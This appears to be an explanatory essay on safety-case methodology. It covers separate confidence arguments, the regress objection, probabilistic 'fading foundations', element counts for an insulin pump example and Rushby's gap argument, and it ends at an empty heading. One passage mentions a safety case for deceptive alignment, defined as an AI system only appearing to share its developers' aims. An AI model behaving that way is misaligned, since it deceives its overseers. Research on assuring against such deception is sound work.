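# Objections to Separate Confidence Arguments in Safety Cases, and the Integrated Alternatives

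## What is a separate confidence argument, and why was it proposed?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Companies write safety cases for aircraft, railways, nuclear plants, oil and gas installations and medical devices. Regulators, customers and independent assessors read them before accepting the system. Engineers call the argument an assurance case when it concerns another property, such as security.

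Evidence can mislead and reasoning can fail, so safety case developers must argue that a system is safe and also show why that argument should be believed. In 2011 four researchers proposed a separate argument for each task. The safety argument covers only hazards and how their risks are reduced, and the confidence argument covers how far a reader should trust the safety argument. This design has since entered standards and guidance. Critics object that the confidence argument would need its own confidence argument, that the split makes the safety case longer, and that reviewers learn little from the confidence argument that they couldn't learn from a better safety argument. The main alternative is an integrated design, in which developers record and answer doubts inside the safety argument.

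### How engineers draw a safety case

Many authors draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram notation that began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, maintains the definition, and SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) gives the elements:

- A goal, drawn as a rectangle, states a claim.
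- A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, describes how a goal follows from the goals beneath it.
- A solution, drawn as a circle, refers to an item of evidence, such as a test report.
- A context element supplies a definition or a document that the reader needs in order to interpret a claim.
- An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported.

A very small safety case might have the top goal "the system is acceptably safe to operate". The strategy below it is "argue over all hazards", with a hazard list as context. Two further goals claim that hazard 1 and hazard 2 are under control, and each ends in a solution. The arrows joining these elements record the author's assertion that one supports another, and SCSC warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

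The literature calls a stated reason to doubt such an argument a defeater, and defeaters can challenge different parts of the argument. Suppose a tenant believes that her smoke alarm will sound in a fire because she heard a beep when she pressed the test button. If the alarm stayed silent last week when the hall filled with smoke, that is a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the claim is false. If the button tests the battery and the horn but not the smoke sensor, that is an undercutting defeater, a reason to think the claim does not follow from the evidence. If the beep came from the flat next door, that is an undermining defeater, a reason to distrust the evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses the terms this way, but usage elsewhere is less settled. SCSC uses "rebuttal" for a challenge with its own supporting argument and "undercutting" for one that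 consists of added facts, and acknowledges in a footnote that another part of the same standard uses the words differently.

### The complaints about single arguments

The two-layer design comes from Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*. They start with common ways that evidence can mislead. A software test can seem to support a claim even though the test cases miss some of the safety requirements, the testers ran a different version of the software, or something corrupted the results before anyone analysed them. At the time, careful authors addressed such doubts in the same diagram as their claims about hazards.

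According to Hawkins and colleagues, the problem was that authors included anything that could have a bearing on safety. Almost everything meets that criterion, so authors had no clear point at which to stop. Arguments grew large and rambling as authors added material "just in case", and nobody noticed among all this material that necessary steps were missing. The link between each element of the argument and any actual risk became less clear, and weak points became hard for both authors and reviewers to see.

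For outside support, they cite the Nimrod Review, Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which they say highlighted many of the same problems. They do not count how many real safety cases have these faults or analyse a faulty one in detail. Their diagnosis therefore rests on experience, which is relevant because Tim Kelly devised the step-by-step method for building arguments that the GSN standard still teaches.

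Separation was meant to help developers know which kind of argument they were writing, and so what would complete it. It was also meant to let reviewers go straight to the parts with thin support. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert and colleagues (2024) emphasize that separation makes the main argument easy to follow while keeping the detailed confidence arguments available to anyone who wants to examine them.

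### What goes in each layer

Everything in the safety argument must have a direct role in the causal chain to a hazard. Every goal must be a claim about the system, its parts or their properties, and documents from the development process may appear only as solutions or context. For example, "The relief valve opens before the tank reaches its pressure limit" can be a goal in the safety argument. "The engineers who tested the valve were competent" belongs in the confidence argument because it is about people and a test rather than the tank.

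The confidence argument may not contain general reassurance either. Each piece of it must attach to one particular assertion, which is something the safety argument takes for granted at one of its links. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish assertions about inferences, context and solutions.

An *asserted inference* is the step from lower claims to a higher one. In the small case above, the author assumes that controlling hazards 1 and 2 is enough to make the system safe. Most steps in safety cases are inductive rather than deductive, so true premises make the conclusion probable but don't guarantee it. Someone therefore has to explain why it is probable enough.

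An *asserted context* is the step of bringing in background information. An author who cites a hazard list assumes that it is the right list for this system in this setting.

An *asserted solution* is the step from evidence to claim. An author who cites stress-test results to show that a component can bear its operating forces assumes that this kind of test can show it and that the testers followed the procedure.

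Whether a document is cited as context or as evidence, its appropriateness and its trustworthiness are separate questions. A document is appropriate if it is the right thing to cite at that point, and trustworthy if it is free from flaws. Hawkins and colleagues think trustworthiness is generally easier to argue, and ask for arguments for both so that neither is overlooked.

An assurance claim point (ACP) links the safety argument to the confidence argument. It is a small, named black rectangle drawn on the arrow where an assertion occurs. Readers can skip the ACP if they accept the assertion, or look up its name to find the part of the confidence argument that supports the assertion.

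### What a confidence argument has to show

At each ACP, the argument should persuade a sceptical audience of three things.

1. *There are grounds for the assertion.* The author breaks the statement "this assertion is true" into smaller claims until evidence can support them. Most of these will be claims about the development process: the test plan, the tools, the control of document versions. The breaking-down should go on until no reasonable observer would deny that the cited item counts in the assertion's favour.

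2. *The author has identified the assurance deficits.* An assurance deficit is a gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence. It differs from a defeater in that nobody yet knows which way the missing evidence would point. Hawkins and colleagues take the case of a program that must always return a value, where nobody has analysed the code for infinite loops. The analysis might find none, or it might find one and wreck the claim. Listing deficits therefore shows where counter-evidence could be hiding, which narrows a search that would otherwise have no bounds.

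3. *The deficits that remain are acceptable.* For each deficit the author can argue that significant counter-evidence is unlikely to exist, or that the safety argument has low sensitivity to the deficit, meaning that it would survive if the worry proved true. The template for an asserted inference asks for at least one of the two.

Before tolerating a deficit, a developer can try to reduce it. The paper lists four ways: change the design (for example, add a hardware backup to software that nobody can verify well enough), restrict how people use the system, add an independent line of evidence to the safety argument, or gather more evidence for the confidence argument. Developers can rarely remove every deficit, and they could collect evidence indefinitely. Hawkins and colleagues therefore follow risk management, where the usual aim is to bring risk as low as reasonably practicable. The effort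 spent on a deficit should reflect its risk, which experts judge from how likely the assertion is to be false and how much damage that would do to the main argument. Hawkins and colleagues attach no numbers to these judgements. They argue that anyone who wants to calculate confidence must first reason in words about where the uncertainty comes from, except where the evidence is purely statistical.

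The fragments then form one overall confidence argument, which must justify any claim that strong evidence in one place makes up for a shortfall in another. It must also consider whether apparently separate lines of argument share a hidden weakness. A comprehensive argument would cover every inference, context and solution. Hawkins and colleagues accept that this may be impractical for a large case, and advise starting with the assertions behind the most significant reductions in risk.

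### The insulin pump

They apply the method to a hypothetical insulin pump. The top goal claims that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The strategy is to address each of five credible hazards: hypoglycaemia (too little sugar in the blood, which too much insulin can cause), hyperglycaemia (too much sugar), electric shock, infection, and allergic reaction to the pump's materials. The argument has four items of context: the design documentation, the hazard list, a description of the patients and where they use the pump, and definitions of "adequately safe" and "routine use". The top level therefore has five ACPs, one on the strategy and one on each item of context.

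The one called ACP.A1 concerns the design documentation. If the documents do not describe the pump faithfully, the whole argument may be about a pump that nobody has built. The paper shows the part of the confidence argument that deals with remaining deficits. In slightly simplified wording it runs:

- Remaining deficits in the *trustworthiness* of the design document are acceptable.
  - The deficit that comes from writing it in a commercial word processor is acceptable.
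    - There are no field reports of faults in the word processor.
    - Testing and analysis of the pump, elsewhere in the argument, limit sensitivity to this deficit.
  - The deficit about whether this is the correct version of the document is acceptable.
- Remaining deficits in the *appropriateness* of the design document are acceptable.
  - The deficit about patients altering their pumps is acceptable.
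    - Patients are generally responsible, and there are no reports of tampering.
    - The pump's own consistency checks would very probably reveal tampering.

The most detailed example is the word processor, which might have corrupted the file so that the document no longer shows what the designers intended. The lack of field reports is meant to show that counter-evidence is unlikely, and the testing to show low sensitivity, because if the document were wrong, people testing the finished pump would see it behave differently from the description.

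A lack of problem reports from the field is weak evidence unless users would be likely to notice a silently altered figure and report it. The testing claim is stronger, as long as the testers have some independent idea of what the pump should do. But it relies on evidence from elsewhere in the case, so the confidence argument is not wholly separate from the argument it is meant to support. Both claims also rest on assumptions of their own, and the example puts no ACP on either.

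Another drawback of the example is that a corrupted word-processor file is a more remote worry than some others about the same pump. One level further down, the safety argument defines "commanded" infusions as those that occur when the patient requests them and in the amount requested. Hawkins and colleagues point out that some pumps communicate over Bluetooth, and that this definition may leave it unclear whether an infusion triggered by an attacker counts as commanded. A reviewer would want to know about this doubt, and an ACP on the definition is an obvious place to record it.

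### Who has taken up the split

The paper reports only "preliminary experience" of clearer arguments and a smaller core safety argument, and gives no figures for either. Its influence came through standards and guidance.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews infusion pumps before they go on sale, recommends, but does not require, a separate argument that the hazard analysis is complete. Its guidance, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), notes that people often call this a confidence case. In the pump example, that argument would cover roughly one ACP, the one on the hazard list. The guidance asks manufacturers to address whether the evidence is sufficient in the argument that links evidence to claim. This recommendation is narrower than the one Jarzębowicz and Wardziński describe in *Integrating confidence and assurance arguments*, where they write that the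 FDA recommends a separate confidence argument as part of an assurance case. The FDA lists the 2011 paper among its further reading, but it did not adopt the full two-layer design.

GSN adopted the ACP in 2021. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard* (2021), a set of slides on the changes between versions 2 and 3, presents the ACP as new notation and explains that the working group moved all of GSN's "extensions" into the main definition section. Version 3 lets authors put an ACP on an element as well as on an arrow, so they can attach doubts about a document's trustworthiness to the document and doubts about its appropriateness to the arrow. This gives the top level of the insulin pump argument nine ACPs instead of five. The definition section covers what the notation permits, not good practice, so the change made ACPs official without recommending their use. Version 3 also introduced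 symbols for challenging and defeating parts of an argument on the diagram itself, which is more like the integrated designs.

SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) endorses separate confidence arguments more firmly. It says that an assurance case should include three separate but connected arguments: a risk argument (its name for the safety argument), a confidence argument, and a conformance argument, which shows that the system meets the requirements of a standard or regulation. It requires less coverage than the 2011 ideal. Authors need a confidence argument only for assertions that are critical, unusual or hard to defend, and the rest need no ACP. Its insulin pump example is also more convincing, because a modelling tool replaces the word processor and engineers inspect the design models by hand for errors as well as relying on the tool's clean record.

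These endorsements are not independent confirmation. The SCSC guidance credits the 2011 paper and repeats its criticisms of single arguments almost word for word, and Hawkins and Kelly both contributed to the GSN standard. The endorsements show that a working group of practitioners found separate confidence arguments worth recommending, but they add no evidence that separation fixes the problems it was designed to fix.

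Newer fields still use the split between risk and confidence arguments. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) sets requirements for arguing that automated vehicles are safe. Its authors include engineers from the truck maker MAN and the testing company TÜV SÜD. The first two requirements are a risk argument and a confidence argument distributed over assurance claim points (ACPs). The requirements also include a "soundness argument" covering the methods used to deal with uncertainty. It may explain why certain assertions received an ACP and how the ACPs together give enough confidence, which would in effect make that part an argument about the confidence argument.

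## Does a confidence argument need a confidence argument of its own?

The two-layer design rests on the idea that readers will not believe an argument unless its author can justify its assumptions. But a confidence argument also has assumptions, and if the same idea applies to them, the safety case needs a third argument to justify the second, a fourth to justify the third, and so on without end. Philosophers call this a regress.

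Taken at face value, the idea that every argument needs a confidence argument does lead to a regress. How serious this objection is depends on whether authors have a good reason to stop adding confidence arguments. Hawkins and colleagues offer some principled reasons and some that are only practical.

### How the regress arises

According to Hawkins and colleagues, a truly comprehensive confidence argument would support every assertion in the safety argument. Read literally, this rule does not require a second confidence argument, because it covers only the safety argument. But the reason behind the rule is that an argument fails to provide assurance if its author cannot justify its assertions, and this applies to a confidence argument about test procedures as much as to a safety argument about hazards.

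Confidence arguments also have the same parts as safety arguments. Authors draw them in GSN, with goals, strategies, context and solutions, so they contain asserted inferences, asserted context and asserted solutions. For example, an author who cites the testers' signed log to show that they followed their procedure assumes that the log is the right evidence and that nobody filled it in afterwards.

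The problem is clearest with the claim that the assurance deficits at an ACP "have been identified", which appears in all of Hawkins and colleagues' templates. Suppose the insulin pump's developer supports this claim with the minutes of a meeting at which four engineers looked for gaps in their knowledge of the hazard list. The step from the minutes to the claim is an asserted solution, so it needs an ACP. The argument at that ACP must show, among other things, that someone has identified the deficits in the minutes. One deficit might be that none of the four engineers had ever treated a patient with diabetes. To show that there are no other such gaps, the developer could hold a second meeting to review the first, but then the minutes of the second meeting need the same support. The claim recurs at every layer because the template for supporting an assertion includes it.

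Hawkins and colleagues do not work through this claim for the pump. They say authors should identify deficits "as completely as practicable", which is a lower standard than finding all of them, but someone still has to judge whether an author has met it.

No critic appears to have clearly made this objection to the two-layer design in print, so it is best treated as a consequence of the design's own reasoning. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) makes a related objection, that a special confidence argument is unnecessary. It argues that confidence in a conclusion depends on confidence in the premises and in the justification for the inference, so anyone with justified confidence in all of these automatically has confidence in the conclusion. This objection concerns redundancy and does not address how the justification for the inference would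 itself be justified.

Other authors have added further levels on purpose. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) describes a method for calculating confidence from degrees of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. It treats the validity of each inferential step as a warrant that the author can justify, and calls this "second-order confidence". An argument for a warrant has inferential steps of its own, so one could ask for third-order confidence. The "soundness argument" that Loba and colleagues require for automated vehicles is already close to a third layer.

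### How fast the layers grow

Hawkins and colleagues do not say how many assertions a full confidence argument would contain, but anyone can count them in the template for an asserted inference. With a single remaining deficit, the template contains at least seven:

- Three inferences. One leads from the three main claims (there are grounds, the author has identified the deficits, the remaining deficits are acceptable) to sufficient confidence. Another leads from the acceptability of each deficit to the acceptability of them all. The last leads to the acceptability of one deficit, either from the claim that counter-evidence is unlikely or from the claim that sensitivity is low.
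- One item of context, which is the list of remaining deficits.
- Three items of evidence, one for each of the three main claims.

The top level of the insulin pump argument has five ACPs. Five confidence arguments with seven assertions each make 35 assertions. If each of those needs a confidence argument of the same size, the next layer has 245 assertions, and the one after that has 1,715.

Even 35 is a low estimate. Four of the five ACPs concern context, for which Hawkins and colleagues adapt their evidence template. That template has separate branches for trustworthiness and appropriateness, and with one deficit on each branch it contains 17 assertions. Using the right template for each ACP gives 75 assertions in the first layer and 965 in the second. Authors could reduce these figures by reusing material, since one argument about the company's document control might support trust in a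 dozen documents.

They could also support only some of the assertions. Suppose that authors support a fraction *f* of the assertions in each layer, and that each supporting argument brings in *k* new ones. Each layer is then *fk* times the size of the layer before. Starting from *N* assertions, the total is

*N* + *N*(*fk*) + *N*(*fk*)² + … = *N* / (1 − *fk*)

as long as *fk* is less than 1. With seven new assertions per argument, authors must support fewer than one in seven. If they support one in ten, the pump's five original assertions lead to a total of about 17. If they support one in five, each layer is 1.4 times as large as the last, and the total has no limit.

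Supporting only some assertions can therefore keep a safety case finite, but an author who supports one assertion in ten needs some reason for leaving the other nine unsupported.

### Regress, circle or stopping point

This problem is much older than safety cases. *Fading Foundations* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2017) traces it to Agrippa, a Greek sceptic who probably lived in the first century AD. Someone who has to give a reason for every reason can do only three things: continue forever, argue in a circle, or stop somewhere. Agrippa's followers thought all three were failures. An endless series never reaches a source of justification, and a circle uses a claim to support itself. Stopping looks arbitrary, because any reason for stopping at a particular point would continue the series.

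Modern philosophers have defended each option. Infinitists accept an endless series of reasons, coherentists think that beliefs can support each other, and foundationalists think that some beliefs need no further support.

Real safety cases have to end the chain of justification somewhere, but they can also contain circular reasoning. In the pump example, the testers who are supposed to catch a corrupted design document might take their expected results from that same document, so the tests and the document would each be used to support the other. Developers who reuse material to keep the confidence argument small are more likely to create this kind of circularity without noticing.

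### Is every inference also a claim?

A different way to avoid the regress is to deny that it ever starts. The best-known regress about inference comes from Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, who published a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise in 1895. Plumer (2018), in *Informal Logic's Infinite Regress*, sets out the argument that they discuss. In words, it is:

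- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: These two things are both equal to a third.
- Z: Therefore these two things are equal to each other.

The tortoise accepts A and B but asks why he must accept Z. Achilles adds a premise, C: if A and B are true, then Z is true. The tortoise accepts C and asks the same question, so Achilles adds D: if A, B and C are true, then Z is true. However many premises Achilles adds, the tortoise still has not inferred Z from them.

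An asserted inference looks very much like premise C. In the small safety case from the previous section, it is the statement "if hazards 1 and 2 are under control, the system is acceptably safe". A confidence argument can support this statement, but the reader must still infer the top goal from the statement and the two lower goals.

Plumer thinks Achilles should never have added C. Philosophers of everyday argument commonly ask whether an argument's premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient for it. According to Plumer, people apply these tests to an argument from outside, and problems arise when someone adds a test to the argument as an extra premise. A person who argues "A, so B" infers B from A without also claiming that A supports B, so she has no extra claim to defend. Plumer also points out that the extra premise would make every argument logically valid. "The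 moon is full, so the pump is safe" is a bad argument, but it becomes valid with the premise "if the moon is full, the pump is safe".

Hawkins and colleagues take the opposite view. They describe a documented safety argument as a collection of assertions that its inferences, context and evidence are good enough. If Plumer is right, whether they are good enough is a question for a reviewer, and a safety argument can be complete without any assurance claim points (ACPs).

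This is a good reply to the demand that authors support every assertion, but the developer still has to answer the reviewer's questions. Suppose a reviewer asks whether hazards 1 and 2 could happen together and make each other worse. The answer will contain new information about the system, so it will be much more useful than Achilles's premise C, which only repeats that the conclusion follows.

Plumer recognises this difference between Achilles, who gives the same answer again and again, and someone who makes progress by giving a new reason each time. He discusses the philosopher Trudy Govier's objection to the idea that arguers must deal with objections, objections to their replies, and so on, which she called "a staircase that mounts forever". Plumer answers that such a series can be harmless in principle, and that practical conditions will provide places to stop. This conclusion is surprisingly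 modest, because elsewhere in the paper he criticises Leo and Louis Groarke for using convention and utility to end regresses.

A layer of a safety case can tell a reviewer something useful, such as that nobody with clinical experience checked the hazard list. But a fourth-layer claim that the review of the review was thorough will usually just repeat the same template. When it does, the reviewer loses nothing if the author omits it.

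### Does confidence drain away?

A regress would do more harm if each additional layer reduced confidence in everything above it. David Hume made an argument like this in *A Treatise of Human Nature*. Someone who thinks a claim is probable should also consider how reliable her own judgement is. That second judgement is only probable too, so it weakens her original belief, and a judgement about it weakens the belief again, until "there remain nothing of the original probability". A person who is 90% sure at every level seems to have to keep multiplying by 0.9, which leaves her about 35% sure after ten levels and about 0.5% sure after fifty.

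Atkinson and Peijnenburg show that this calculation leaves something out. Let A be a claim and B the claim that supports it. The law of total probability states that

P(A) = P(A|B) × P(B) + P(A|not B) × P(not B)

where P(A|B) means the probability that A is true if B is true. The first product covers the cases in which A is true and its support holds. The second covers the cases in which A is true even though its support fails. Hume's calculation has only the first product, which amounts to assuming that A is always false when B is false.

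The philosophers C. I. Lewis and Bertrand Russell made the same mistake. Hans Reichenbach pointed it out to Russell in a letter in March 1949, and Russell admitted it within a month. But Lewis doubted that the missing product would help, and challenged Reichenbach to prove that an endless series could settle on anything other than zero. Reichenbach died in 1953, apparently without replying. Atkinson and Peijnenburg give the proof in their book.

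The simplest version of the proof needs only a little algebra. Suppose that an assertion has a 0.95 probability of being true if its support holds and a 0.20 probability if its support fails, and that these figures are the same at every layer. If the support has probability *p*, the assertion has probability

0.95*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*) = 0.20 + 0.75*p*

Applying this formula repeatedly brings the result closer to 0.80, the value the formula leaves unchanged (0.20 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.80). More generally, if the two probabilities are α and β, the results converge to β / (1 − α + β).

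In a long series, the bottom claim has little effect on the probability of the top assertion. Each layer multiplies the bottom claim's influence by 0.75. After ten layers, the top assertion has a probability of 0.811 if the bottom claim is certainly true and 0.755 if it is certainly false. Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this effect "fading foundations".

Confidence arguments usually fit this calculation better than Hume's. Hume's result is correct only when each claim is sure to be false if the one below it is false. But the pump might still be safe even if the word processor corrupted its design document.

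Atkinson and Peijnenburg show that a series of probabilities about probabilities has the same mathematical form as a chain of reasons. This matters because someone might object that a confidence argument isn't another link in such a chain, since it is a judgement about a judgement. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that a person would know effectively nothing about a claim if all she had was a 0.9 probability that there is a 0.9 probability that its probability is 0.9, and so on. Calculating the claim's probability requires one more figure, the probability of each statement if the statement about it is false. If that figure is 0.3, the probability of the original claim goes from 0.84 to 0.804 to 0.782 as more levels are added, and settles at 0.75.

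Atkinson and Peijnenburg's results are less reassuring for arguments with branches. The figure of 0.80 is for a single chain, in which each assertion has one support, but most assertions in a confidence argument depend on several things. They also give a formula for assertions with two independent supports. If an assertion has a probability of 0.95 when both supports hold and 0.20 otherwise, the series settles at about 0.245. The table compares the three calculations, each starting from a bottom layer that is certainly true.

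| Layers | Multiplying by 0.9 | One support each | Two supports each, both needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.80 | 0.245 |

If either support is enough alone, the same formula gives about 0.95, so the result depends heavily on whether the supports are alternatives or all necessary. In the extreme case where all seven assertions in the inference template are necessary and independent, the probability settles at about 0.20, which is hardly better than no support. Real assertions are rarely all necessary or fully independent, but Hume's worry is partly justified for a safety case that needs many separate things to be true at once.

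Chains that come very close to strict deduction are also an exception. If each claim makes the next almost certain when true and almost impossible when false, the bottom claim can keep its influence however long the chain becomes. Someone then has to supply a probability for the bottom claim before any of the others has one.

The mathematics also doesn't distinguish a good argument from a circular one, since a closed loop of claims that support each other gives 0.80 with the same figures. Whether the result is meaningful depends on where the 0.95 and the 0.20 come from. Atkinson and Peijnenburg say that such probabilities come from observation and experiment, and they don't try to persuade a sceptic who doubts all observation. This works well for their main example, a trait that bacteria inherit, because a laboratory can measure how often it passes from mother to daughter. Safety engineers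 would find it much harder to measure how often a hazard list is complete when a review has found no gaps. The proof refutes the general claim that an endless series of doubts must destroy confidence, but developers can't use it to calculate how much confidence a particular safety case deserves.

One sensible place to stop is where further layers could not change the answer by more than a margin the author set in advance. Atkinson and Peijnenburg contrast this rule with the advice of Rescher and of Peter Klein, an infinitist, to stop at a claim too obvious to need support. The two rules can give different stopping points, because a claim that is far from obvious may still make no practical difference to the conclusion.

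### The stopping rules in the two-layer design

Hawkins and colleagues apply a version of the "obvious" test to the grounds of an assertion. The author can stop once every reasonable observer would agree that the cited item counts in the assertion's favour. This rule is principled, because it ends the argument where nobody really disagrees, but it doesn't establish how much the item counts. A reviewer can agree that a word processor's clean record counts in favour of a design document and still think that it counts for almost nothing. Reasonable observers can also share a blind spot, so their agreement can't show that the author has found all the deficits.

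For the deficits that remain, the rule is to match effort to risk, which experts judge partly from how much damage a false assertion would do to the safety argument. The question about damage is a principled one. If the safety argument would survive even if the worry were true, no further layer about that worry can change the decision. [The integrated method Assurance 2.0 applies a similar test to a whole case.]

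Low sensitivity in this sense corresponds closely to a small difference, in the calculation above, between the probability of an assertion when its support holds and its probability when the support fails. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.20, the difference is 0.75, and it takes eleven layers before the bottom claim can change the probability of the top claim by less than 0.05. With 0.60 and 0.40, the difference is 0.20, and two layers are enough. An author who can show low sensitivity early therefore has a good reason not to write the later layers.

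Cost can be a good practical reason to stop collecting evidence, but it doesn't make the assertion any more likely to be true. When a serious doubt is too expensive to resolve, changing the system is often better than extending the argument. Hawkins and colleagues suggest, among other responses, adding a hardware backup, which makes the safety argument less sensitive to a doubt about the software. However, the experts' judgement about risk is itself an assertion, and the templates have no place for an argument that it is correct.

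The advice to cover only the most important assertions is also a practical measure, and Hawkins and colleagues present it as one. It keeps the case finite, but not having time to argue for the remaining assertions is no reason to believe them.

An assertion's importance is also a poor guide to how doubtful it is. The inference that the whole pump is safe if every hazard is controlled is extremely important, yet Hawkins and colleagues say it is simple to defend because arguing over hazards is a widely accepted strategy. The definition of a "commanded" infusion affects only one branch of the argument, but it may not cover an attack over Bluetooth. The later SCSC guidance is better on this point because it calls for confidence arguments where assertions are critical, unusual or hard to defend.

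An author who chooses which assertions her confidence argument covers by both importance and doubtfulness has a principled reason to leave out the rest, because she knows of no serious doubt about them that would change the decision. If she is wrong, a reviewer can name such a doubt, and she can answer it without first writing a confidence argument for the confidence argument.

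## Does the split enlarge the case without adding insight?

Even if authors stop after one layer, a confidence argument gives them more to write and reviewers more to read. The extra work is worthwhile if reviewers learn something from it that they couldn't learn from a better safety argument. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) presents the most detailed case for doubting that they do. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the California research institute SRI International, thinks that most confidence claims belong elsewhere in the safety case or nowhere at all.

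### How much larger does the case become?

Hawkins and colleagues don't report the size of either layer, so these figures come from counting the shapes in their diagrams. The top level of the insulin pump argument has 11 elements: six goals, one strategy and four items of context.

Before an author lists any assurance deficits, the template for an inference has six elements: the goal that there is sufficient confidence in the inference, the three main claims beneath it, and a strategy and a context element for dealing with the deficits. The two-branched template for evidence and context has 11. The top level's five ACPs, one on an inference and four on context, therefore need 6 + (4 × 11) = 50 elements. The table adds the next level of the hypoglycaemia branch, the only other part of the pump's safety argument that the paper shows.

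| Part of the pump argument | Safety argument | ACPs | Confidence argument, before any deficits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top level | 11 elements | 1 inference, 4 contexts | 50 elements |
| Next level, hypoglycaemia | 10 more | 2 inferences, 3 contexts | 45 more |
| Total | 21 | 10 | 95 |

At both levels, the confidence argument is about four and a half times as large as the safety argument. Each deficit adds two or three elements, and the branches of the evidence template also need their own strategy and list of deficits. With one deficit on every list, the top level grows from 50 elements to between 84 and 93. These figures exclude the evidence itself.

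Apart from the names of the five assertions, nothing in the first 50 elements is specific to an insulin pump. The useful information is in the elements about deficits, and even there it is sparse. The fragment about remaining deficits in the pump's design documentation has 11 elements, as many as the whole top level of the safety argument. Seven are general claims, strategies, or statements that a particular deficit is acceptable. Only the other four give a reason to believe any of these claims, such as the lack of field reports about the word processor.

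The number of ACPs is a poor guide to size. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) shows the same top level with nine ACPs instead of five, but the two branches of the 2011 template already covered the extra four. Nine arguments of six elements each would have 54 elements, hardly more than 50. The version in SCSC's guidance has seven ACPs because it leaves out the trustworthiness of the definitions and of the patient details.

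No published safety case seems to report the sizes of both layers, so nobody can say whether the pump is typical. The notation is still in use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) includes ACPs in an example case about deceptive alignment, a hazard in which an AI system only appears to share its developers' aims. The nearest work on size, Diemert and Weber's *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026), concerns a different technique. It models how the effort of putting numbers on confidence grows with the size of the argument, and cites earlier findings that the extra effort discourages practitioners from using such methods. Writing confidence arguments in words might discourage them too, but that is a guess.

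### What the count leaves out

Hawkins and colleagues claimed that the split makes the *core* safety argument smaller, not the whole safety case. A reader who only wants to know how the pump's makers control its hazards can stop after 11 elements. Hawkins and colleagues also allow selective coverage for large cases, and an author who covers only the hazard list adds 11 elements to the top level instead of 50.

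Authors can also avoid much of the repetition. Version 3 of GSN lets them draw a repeated fragment once and list the details of each copy in a table. In their slides on the new version, SCSC give an example with brake and fuel control software for an aircraft. One of its goals is that the ways the software may contribute to a hazard "are completely and correctly identified", and the argument for this goal is in a separate confidence module. The table lists five hazards, so the author draws the goal once and gets five copies.

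With the same technique, the pump's four context arguments would need one drawing of 11 elements and a table with four rows. Adding the inference argument would bring the total to 17 elements instead of 50. This saves drawing, but each row still needs its own evidence, and someone still has to consider what could be wrong with each document. Identical wording may make that harder, because a hazard list and a definition can be wrong in different ways.

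Authors don't have to draw the confidence argument as a diagram. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group requires a confidence argument for each ACP but accepts a paragraph of accompanying text. Four or five sentences about the hazard list could replace a diagram of 11 elements and would probably be easier to read.

The count also lacks a fair baseline, because an author who wrote a single argument and took the same doubts seriously would have to answer them somewhere. Much of the material would therefore appear in either design. The split itself adds the ACPs, the claims that confidence is sufficient, and the claims that someone has identified the deficits. The figures show that these elements make up most of the full templates, but not that a safety case without a separate confidence argument would be four or five times smaller.

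So the complaint about size is weak against an author who selects assertions carefully and writes short explanations, but much stronger against the comprehensive version of the design. A more basic problem is that a reviewer might not know what to do with even a short confidence argument.

### The gap argument

Rushby divides the steps in a safety case into reasoning steps, which go from claims to a higher claim, and evidential steps, which go from evidence to a claim. He thinks reasoning steps should be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Most authors accept inductive steps and support them with confidence claims, which strengthen the argument if they are true but wouldn't by themselves break it if they were false.

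He finds examples in DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft. One section covers checking that the software's high-level requirements correctly represent what the system needs. Two of its objectives do this directly, by requiring that nothing is missing and nothing is superfluous. Five others have a less obvious purpose, such as the objective that the requirements should be verifiable. Unverifiable requirements might still be correct, but they would be harder to check, so this objective raises confidence in the other checks.

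To see what a confidence claim could add to a reasoning step, suppose that the premises *p*₁ to *p*ₙ support a conclusion *c* inductively:

*p*₁ and *p*₂ and … and *p*ₙ **suggest** *c*

Rushby assumes that some further premise, *a*, would make the step deductive:

*a* and *p*₁ and *p*₂ and … and *p*ₙ **imply** *c*

For example, an engineer might argue that an aircraft system is safe because it is safe in the air, on the ground, and in transition between the two. The missing premise is that the aircraft has no other modes of operation. Rushby concludes that a step is a fallacy if nobody can think of a premise that would repair it.

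All the doubt about the inductive step is therefore doubt about *a*. According to Rushby, anyone who knew anything about *a* would be irresponsible to leave it out. The author has left it out, so she must know nothing about it and can't estimate how large the doubt is.

People can learn how big a gap is without learning what is in it, so this last inference does not follow. Suppose two teams list the pump's hazards independently. One team finds 20 and the other finds 15, and 12 hazards appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If its 15 are also 60% of all the hazards, the total is 25. Together the teams have found 23, which leaves about two that nobody has named.

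The estimate is rough, and it fails if both teams miss the same things, but it does give information about an unknown *a*. Rushby could reply that "the list is complete" should then appear in the argument as a premise, with the two teams' results as evidence for or against it. This is a good reply, but it shifts the question from whether anyone can assess the gap to where the assessment should go.

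### Premise, explanation or neither

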